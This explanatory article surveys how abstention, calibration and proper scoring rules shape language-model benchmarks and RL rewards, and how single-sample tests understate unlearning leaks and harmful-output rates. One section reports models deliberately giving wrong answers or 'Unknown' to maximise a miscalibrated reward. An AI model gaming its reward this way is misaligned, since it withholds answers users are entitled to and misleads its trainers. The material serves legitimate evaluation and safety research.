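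When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which Artificial Analysis defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct.

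Scores have risen sharply since then, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means that about 12% of its answers were errors. When the leading model doesn't get a question right, it still guesses wrongly more often (about 57% of the time) than it abstains or gives a partial answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the same responses would score about −29, because each error would lose nine points.

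Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a rate of 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, makes up 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, more than the 4.5 earned by a model that answered every question and got 45% right.

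Combining the two figures can penalise correct answers. A model with 790 correct answers, 120 errors and 90 abstentions on 1,000 questions, close to the current leader's record, would get 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its non-hallucination rate, a total of 10.04. If it correctly answered ten of the questions it had declined, it would get 8.00 points for accuracy. But the same 120 errors would make up 60% of its errors and abstentions instead of 57%, so its points for non-hallucination would fall to 2.00 and its total to 10.00. This can't happen with a threshold score, because a correct answer always earns more than an abstention.

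The index scores HLE-Diamond, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, by single-sample accuracy alone, so abstaining earns nothing. A newer index from Artificial Analysis includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, distinguishes models' knowledge from their behaviour when they lack it. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, most of the open models it compares and two of three leading proprietary ones guessed at nearly every question they couldn't answer correctly. The Jais 3 models mostly abstained on such questions.

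### Learning when to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and train a separate program, a selector, to decide which of its answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared both approaches using Qwen3-14B. For the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each sampled response according to its threshold score. For the second, they trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was correct.

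The selector worked better than a simpler filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers. On TriviaQA, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector increased the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The reinforcement learning variants showed no consistent gains. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter but scored below a model that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so this is the same difficulty with new questions that Moon found.

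In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models for the cause of poor abstention. Before each model wrote anything, they measured how strongly it favoured starting an answer over starting an abstention. This preference tended to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. By switching parts of the networks on and off, the researchers found that a small share, typically about 5%, controlled the decision. Parts in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and parts in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision.

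A small classifier that used the activity of these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did, with 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. The models therefore had usable information that their responses didn't reflect. However, Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked essential information. These may be easier to recognise than a well-formed question about a fact the model has never learned.

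Other training methods set a confidence threshold implicitly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and it first estimates the chance of success on each question. Its basic reward for declining is 1 minus an adjusted version of that chance, so answering is the better choice when the adjusted chance is above one half. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, that reward is the confidence threshold, and the model should stop once its chance of success falls below it.

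Training with penalties can also teach a model to decline every question. Many training methods compare several responses to the same question, and the comparison gives no learning signal if all the responses are abstentions with the same reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a caution for the proposal to penalise errors.

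### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer can set a maximum error rate instead of choosing a penalty, then find the confidence cut-off that achieves it. Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes a version by Yadkori and colleagues in which the model abstains whenever a confidence score is below the cut-off.

The developer needs calibration questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, she counts the false answers that remain, treating abstentions as harmless. She adds one to the count to allow for the next, unseen question, and chooses the lowest cut-off that meets the target. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, at most 49 false answers may remain, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. If new questions come from the same source, the chance of a false answer to the next one is then at most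 5%, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, though a poor score leads to more abstentions.

This guarantee limits the error rate across all questions, which, as Terven and colleagues point out, differs from the error rate among the questions the system answers. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of those wrong and still meet the 5% target. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) addresses this with separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct.

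A low error rate among the answers also has a minimum cost in abstentions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of questions that any method must decline if it makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed. When each answer is simply right or wrong, this share is

(error rate without abstaining − target) ÷ (1 − target)

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, it must decline at least a third of them to bring the error rate among its answers down to 10%. A third is enough only if every abstention replaces an error, which leaves about 6.7 errors in 66.7 answers. In practice, a model that uses confidence scores to decide when to abstain also withholds some correct answers, so it must decline more than a third.

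*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarantee to the distribution from which the model samples. The method adds abstention as a possible response with a small fixed probability. Another language model rates the claims in each response, and the method excludes every response whose combined rating is below a cut-off. It then scales up the remaining probabilities, including that of abstaining, so that they add to 1.

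As a result, the chance of abstaining depends on the question. Suppose it starts at 5%. The final chance is about 6% if 80% of the model's own responses pass the cut-off, and about 84% if only 1% pass. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave more useful responses than deleting doubtful claims from finished text, with the same statistical guarantee.

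## What happens when these scores become training rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely. Using a score as the reward therefore pushes the model towards whatever behaviour scores highest, so training can test the theory of scoring rules. If single-sample accuracy favours overconfidence, a model trained on it should give its most common answers even more often, including when they are wrong. The test is imperfect because training usually stops long before a model reaches the best possible score.

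The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is single-sample accuracy.

### Training on correctness alone

Fan tested this reward on mathematics by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Training ran for 150 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. Fan then sampled 16 responses to each problem in MATH-500.

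Training raised single-sample accuracy at temperature 1 from 0.388 to 0.514. Lowering the untrained model's temperature to 0.6 achieved about as much, with an accuracy of 0.515. Training raised accuracy at that lower temperature to 0.557. The accuracy of a vote among the 16 responses fell from 0.680 to 0.668, and pass@16 stayed at 0.836.

Fan split the error rate at temperature 1 into four layers to see which errors had disappeared. The layers add up exactly to that rate, and the table gives each as a percentage of responses.

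| Source of error | How Fan measures it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at a high temperature | Accuracy at 0.6 minus accuracy at 1 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| The right answer is the most common, but other answers also appear | Vote accuracy minus accuracy at 0.6 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| The right answer appears but loses the vote | Pass@16 minus vote accuracy | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| The right answer never appears | 1 minus pass@16 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
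| Total | 1 minus accuracy at 1 | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The whole improvement came from eliminating errors that a lower temperature or a vote could have removed without an answer key. Vote accuracy fell by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500, which is too few to show that voting got worse. But vote accuracy should have risen if the model had learned to solve new problems. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 0.567 to 0.537.

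Fan's explanation is that concentrating on the most common answer is rewarded on most problems. Across five models, the right answer was already the most common one on roughly 78% to 96% of the problems with both right and wrong samples. Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, a general shift towards the most common answer also makes wrong answers more likely on the rest.

Other models improved for different reasons. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% under greedy decoding in 25 steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the problem and began solving it. A small reasoning model gained up to 5.5 points, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when Fan forced both versions to answer at the length limit. None of these runs shows what much longer training does to a large model.

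### Taking out the bonus for agreement

Fan's identity, which expresses accuracy as half the Brier score plus half the collision probability, suggests a remedy. Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO) reduces each response's reward by the share of the other responses that give the same answer. A correct answer that matches 15% of the other responses gets a reward of 0.85, and a wrong answer that matches half of them gets −0.5.

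On average, this reward moves the model toward a higher Brier score. An estimate of the score itself gives two points for a correct answer and deducts the same share. This reward gives only one point because making an answer more likely affects both samples in a pair, which doubles the weight of the deduction.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 15% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and seven other wrong answers 5% each. After subtracting the average reward, as training does, the two rewards give these signals:

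| Answer | Correctness reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.15) | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Common wrong answer (0.50) | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Each rare wrong answer (0.05) | −0.15 | +0.09 |

The Brier reward pushes the common error down more than twice as hard as the correctness reward does, and it slightly favours the rare errors. It also gives a signal when every sampled answer is wrong, whereas the correctness reward is then the same for all of them and the model learns nothing.

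But subtracting the group's average brings part of the bonus back. Each response counts in its own reward and in the shares that determine the other responses' rewards, so subtracting the average partly cancels the deduction. A seventh of the bonus remains with eight responses, and all of it remains with two. Fan corrects this by scaling up the deduction.

PSPO uses the Brier reward for the first 80% of training, then gradually restores the bonus to improve single answers. Fan has tested it only in simulations. Each simulated problem has five possible answers, and the model can learn both a general preference for the usual answer and features that identify the exceptions. The table shows the results when the model learns these features ten times more slowly than the general preference.

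| Simulated test result | Correctness reward (GRPO) | Brier reward throughout | Brier reward, then the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy, temperature 1 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| Single-sample accuracy, temperature 0.6 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.788 |
| Accuracy of the most probable answer | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.808 |
| Pass@16 | 0.866 | 0.978 | 0.958 |

With the correctness reward, the model concentrated on the usual answers before it had learned the exceptions. The right answer's probability fell below 1% on 21% of the problems where it began as a minority answer. Correct samples then became too rare for the model to learn from.

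This advantage depends on the assumed learning speeds. When the model could learn the features as fast as the general preference, its most probable answer was right about equally often with either reward (0.822 and 0.824), though the Brier reward still gave a higher pass@16. Nobody yet knows which simulation better resembles a real language model, and Fan says tests on large models are under way.

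*SanSi* (2026) trained a real model with a reward of the same form on a simpler task, choosing from a fixed list of options. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Over three training runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, and calibration error was 6.4% to 9.3%. Ordinary supervised training gave similar accuracy and a slightly higher calibration error in every run. These results show that the reward works in practice, but not how much overconfidence it prevents, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone.

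*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that such tasks do not require sampling when the right option is known, because a developer can avoid random variation by applying the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities. Training on open questions with long reasoning still requires samples.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

Yu and colleagues trained models on factual questions with Calibration with Semantic Reward, which adds a second part to the usual 0/1 reward. For a correct response, this part is the share of the other responses that agree with it, and for a wrong response, it is the share that disagree. The aim is to make agreement a sign of correctness, so that a system can measure confidence by sampling.

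The researchers trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The models had to answer from memory. The tests used new HotpotQA questions and three other sets of factual questions, with 16 sampled answers per question. The table gives averages over the four sets, in percent.

| Model | Calibration error: original | Trained on correctness | With the agreement reward | Accuracy: original | Trained on correctness | With the agreement reward |
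|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 41.6 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen | 25.9 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 20.6 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

Qwen's calibration error fell by 57%, the largest reduction. Training on correctness alone left calibration about the same. Compared with training on correctness, the agreement reward lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points for Llama and 1.0 point for Qwen, but did not lower it for Mistral. The largest drop was on HotpotQA itself, where Llama reached 27.0% instead of 30.8%.

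Yu and colleagues measure confidence as *e* to the power of minus the semantic entropy, rather than as the top answer's share. In the register of 100 people, the matching distribution has a confidence of 0.36 on this measure, close to its single-sample accuracy of 0.38. Four other ways of measuring confidence from the samples gave similar improvements in nearly every comparison.

### Is the agreement reward proper?

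The weight of the agreement part rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At a weight of 1, a correct response earns 1 plus its agreement with the others, and a wrong one earns 1 minus its agreement. Apart from the constant 1, the two rewards compare as follows, where *q* is the probability of the sampled answer:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reward | q | −q |
| Brier reward | 1 − q | −q |

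Both rewards penalize common errors, but as a correct answer becomes more common, the Brier reward shrinks and the agreement reward grows.

For a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, the average agreement reward is

1 + sum of (2b(a) − 1) × q(a)² over all answers a

In the register, the matching distribution earns 0.94 and a model that always answers A earns 1.00. The reward is therefore improper.

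It doesn't always favour concentration, though. When every answer is right less than half the time, a model can score higher by spreading its answers over enough false ones than by repeating its best guess. Suppose the proportions were 45% from A, 30% from B and 25% from C. Always answering A would score 0.90 and the matching distribution about 0.91, but a model that spread its answers evenly over twenty towns where nobody in the register lives would score 0.95.

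The reward is highest when the model repeats an answer that is probably right and otherwise varies its answers from sample to sample. A system that samples many times and checks agreement can treat this variation as an abstention, but a person who receives one response gets a false answer.

The trained models did not go that far, since their accuracy held up. But Yu and colleagues saw something similar when they used the agreement part alone. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. An improper reward can still improve calibration over a short training run if the model starts out overconfident, as these models did.

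### Stating a confidence with the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the information about uncertainty into the response itself. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer followed by a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual 0/1 score minus a Brier penalty on the confidence:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct, and −c² if it is wrong

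This reward equals twice the score from averaging over all confidence thresholds, so the best confidence to state is the answer's true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

In the register, the best response is always "A, 50%", which gets an average reward of 0.25. A model that sampled towns in the right proportions and stated the correct confidence for each would average only 0.16. RLCR thus still favours collapsing the answer distribution onto A, which gives people from town C a wrong answer. The stated 50% preserves some of the information that the collapse removes, because it shows that the answer may be wrong.

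Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on factual questions and on mathematics. They took the factual questions from HotpotQA and removed some of the supporting paragraphs.

| Training and test material | Accuracy: correctness reward | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: correctness reward | Calibration error: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

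With an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37, the model scored as if it had claimed to be certain every time. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty first lowered the error only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

RLCR had a smaller advantage over a second model trained to judge the answers, which had calibration errors of 0.07 on facts and 0.10 on mathematics. RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. After training on HotpotQA, its average calibration error on six other question sets was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward.

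A confidence in one answer doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to responses that list several answers with a confidence for each. For the register, the ideal response would be "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%", which states the whole distribution.

On factual questions, Qwen3-8B found more correct answers by listing three in one response than RLCR did in three separate responses (0.27 per question against 0.22), and it used about a third as many tokens. It also found more correct answers on medical diagnosis, but the first answer on its list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

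### Proper scores that reward wrong answers

A proper penalty on confidence doesn't make a reward safe by itself, because the model controls its answer as well as its confidence. If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, a model can get the maximum reward and be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Adding a point for correctness fixes the problem only if the penalty is small enough. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 30% earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic score at full weight, that threshold is about 65%.

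*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in practice. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with each reward. The factual questions are again from HotpotQA, with some sources removed.

| Reward | Facts, easy | Facts, hard | Mathematics, easy | Mathematics, hard |
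|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models gave up mostly on the harder factual questions, as the theory predicts, but they gave up on every question in this mathematics set. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is not false, but the models also stopped answering questions they could have got right. Giving the logarithmic score a much smaller weight prevented this collapse.

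### Does the stated confidence match the samples?

A stated confidence is part of a sampled response, so it can vary from one response to the next. Yu and colleagues examined a Llama model trained with RLCR and grouped its responses by meaning. Responses with the same answer often stated different confidences, and the stated confidence did not correspond to how many responses gave that answer. Even for one fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several confidence values.

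Damani and colleagues had found more stability in their Qwen model. When it reassessed the same answer several times, its assessments usually varied little. The two findings are compatible because this test left out the variation that comes from different wordings and lines of reasoning, and the models also differed.

Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidences in different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar question sets they were often higher, which means the model was too confident in answers that contradict one another.

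In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state confidence that matches the agreement among its own samples. They call this faithful calibration, as opposed to factual calibration, which compares confidence with correctness. Their reward also includes terms for correctness and factual calibration, and gives extra credit when the model accurately predicts how faithful its confidence is.

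Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen's from 0.54 to 0.83. With prompts designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

Faithfulness lets a reader learn from one response what repeated sampling would have revealed. It doesn't protect against persistent errors, because a model that gives the same false answer in every sample is perfectly faithful when it states a confidence of 100%.

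People usually express doubt in words instead of numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to add hedges that match the agreement among samples, without changing the distribution of answers. In the register example, such a model would still answer C a fifth of the time, but with a phrase that signals low confidence, whereas RLCR would train it to stop answering C.

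Words are less precise, however. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence or 70%. The same paper found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless developers prompt or train the models specifically for this.

### Five proper scores for forecasting

Strictly proper scores all have the same optimum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which one a developer uses for training. They used forecasts of news events, such as whether a ceasefire would be signed by a certain date. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with five different scores and kept the other settings the same. The model stated a probability for each event, and the researchers sampled five forecasts for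 each of 965 test questions.

Two of the scores come from the beta family, which gives some confidence thresholds more weight than others. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%. The spherical score is another standard proper scoring rule.

| Training reward | Brier loss (lower is better) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
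| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts lie well below 50%, where this score is least sensitive.

The rules can train different behaviour because they share the same best forecast but differ in how much worse they score the others, and training responds to those differences. Suppose a model samples forecasts of 1%, 50% and 90% for an event that happens. After subtracting the group's average, the logarithmic score gives them −2.80, +1.11 and +1.70, and the Brier score gives −0.57, +0.16 and +0.40. The 50% forecast gets about 65% as much credit as the 90% forecast under the logarithmic score, but only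 41% under the Brier score. The logarithmic score therefore mainly trains the model to avoid the 1% forecast, while the Brier score puts relatively more weight on moving from 50% to 90%.

A rule can also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues use a reward that gives *c* for a correct answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04. A model that can't find the exact probability therefore does better under Tan's reward to err on the low side. In their tests on facts and mathematics, models trained with such rewards generally stated lower confidence relative to their accuracy.

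Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information about the outcome, and less noise (random variation between forecasts). The Brier reward increased information more, while the logarithmic reward reduced noise more. Noise matters less when several forecasts can be combined. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss from 0.165 to 0.161.

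Most of these comparisons used one training run per reward. When the researchers ran the logarithmic and Brier conditions three times each, the average AUROC was identical and the logarithmic reward had a slightly lower Brier loss, so the small differences in overall accuracy were probably due to chance. The difference in information and noise remained. Average calibration error was also lower with the logarithmic reward (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst logarithmic run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

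## Do single-sample scores mislead safety evaluations?

Evaluators often test a model's safety the way they test its factual accuracy, by collecting one response to each prompt and having a person or another model judge it. Some tests look for harmful instructions or private information, and others look for lies. A single response per prompt can mislead evaluators because it may come from a decoding method that users don't get, it may miss rare failures, and it doesn't show whether a false answer was a guess or a lie.

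### Leaks that greedy decoding misses

Developers sometimes need a model to stop giving out particular information, such as private data or copyrighted text. Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it loses this information but keeps its other abilities. Researchers have mostly used greedy decoding to check whether unlearning worked.

Suppose an unlearned model refuses a question with probability 0.6 and reveals the answer with probability 0.4, and the two responses start with different tokens. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so a test that uses it finds no leak. But at temperature 1, the model reveals the answer 40% of the time. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would overstate the leak rate as 100% instead of 60%.

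Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a response as a leak if it contained the keyword of the correct answer. Under greedy decoding the model seemed to have forgotten the material, but its sampled responses still included correct answers. They also tried several unlearning methods on a small model that had learned facts about invented authors, and drew 1,024 responses to one question. Some of the resulting models had identical greedy scores but leaked very different amounts when sampled.

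The same team found that greedy decoding understated harmful output. On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, three older open models looked mostly safe under greedy decoding, but none was reliably safe under sampling.

However, greedy decoding doesn't always give a lower figure than sampling. For two of the unlearning methods, average leakage over many samples matched the greedy score, although individual samples varied considerably. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that they complied with harmful requests least often, 3.0% of the time, at temperature 1. Some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the true rate is higher than the greedy score, and has to sample with the settings that users get.

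### How leakage grows with repeated sampling

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an unlearned model leaks when someone asks it the same question several times. Each response gets a leakage score from 0 to 1, and leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k responses. If each response either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k responses leaks, which is the same as pass@k with leaks counted instead of successes.

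The researchers drew 200 responses per question and calculated how often a random batch of k of them would contain a leak. For example, if 2 of the 200 responses leak, a random batch of 100 contains at least one of them about 75% of the time. This estimate is unbiased and varies less than the result from a single batch of k responses.

The table shows leak@k in percent for questions about invented authors, with sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1. A second model judged whether each response implied the true answer. The control model never saw the facts being tested. NPO, LoUK and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is the researchers' own.

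| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Control | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The control's figures show that much of this "leakage" is lucky guessing. A model could guess, for example, what field an author's books focus on. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 128 attempts have a 72% chance of including at least one correct answer. NPO's 74.5% is therefore less informative than its lead over the control, which grows from 3.7 points with one response to 12.3 points with 128. Repeated sampling reveals retained information that one response would miss, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

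A score far below the control's isn't necessarily better either. A model without the relevant knowledge still gets some answers right by chance, so a model that almost never answers correctly must be declining these questions or specifically avoiding the true answers.

The number of responses can also change which method looks best. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one response, but more often with 128. Such reversals were uncommon, and the methods mostly kept the order they had under greedy decoding. With a top-p of 0.2, which removes all but the most likely tokens, leakage on these questions hardly grew with more responses, even at temperature 1.

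Average leakage also hides large differences between questions. If NPO leaked each answer in 20.6% of its responses, eight responses per question would reveal 84% of the answers. The measured figure was 47.6%, so NPO must leak some answers often and others rarely or never.

### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *p*, it produces *n* independent responses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

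upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 responses this gives 2.95%, so a test that finds no failures is compatible with almost 30,000 failures in a million similar requests. Dividing 3 by *n* is a good approximation for all but small samples.

| Responses | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a 1% failure rate | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
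| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last two columns give the chance of at least one failure. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing 100 responses without a failure, so a developer who tests three such models this way should expect about one to pass.

Scholten and colleagues use the general version of this bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with some failures. With one failure in 100 responses, it rises to 4.7%. For the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, the bound exceeded 10% on 38% of the questions. The samples couldn't rule out a leak rate above 10% on those questions, but they don't show that the model leaked that often.

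The bound applies only to whatever the evaluator sampled from. A hundred responses to one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt. One response to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts bounds the average failure rate over all the prompts they were drawn from, but the model could still fail every time on a few of those prompts.

### One verdict per prompt

Larsen measured how often a single response gets the same verdict as many samples. He or she ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model classed each response as refusing, complying or partly complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response still matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

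A single response can miss a rare failure even when agreement is high. If a model refuses a prompt in 19 runs and complies in one, the overall verdict is a refusal and 95% of single runs match it, but the compliant run could be the one that matters for safety.

The judge also causes some of the instability. Larsen compared two judge models, which disagreed on 10.9% of labels, more often than Llama's single responses differed from its overall verdicts. Unclear cases may partly explain this. Labels varied substantially for 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text, where what counts as harm is debatable, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

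Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama and Qwen would therefore look equally safe in a greedy test, although their rates differ by ten points over 10,000 samples.

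With so many responses, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly calls one harmless response in 10,000 harmful, it will flag 63% of completely safe requests at least once. The judge can't have erred that often on all the models, since it flagged far fewer requests for Olmo. But its errors may depend on how a model writes, so the exact shares are less certain than the large increase.

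### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

Failures can be rare because few prompts cause them or because sampling seldom produces them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists recent work on both kinds of rarity. Developers care about the combined effect of the two, since a released model answers many more prompts than any test contains.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of failure for each test prompt, then tries to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculate the model's probability of writing a specific harmful text, so they can measure tiny probabilities without sampling until a failure appears.

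The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest prompts to larger sets. Suppose the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁶ in a set of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ in a set of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, which gives a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. In practice, they fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

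Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to look, but a tenfold error can be the difference between an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one. In wider tests of the worst prompt, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts users will send.

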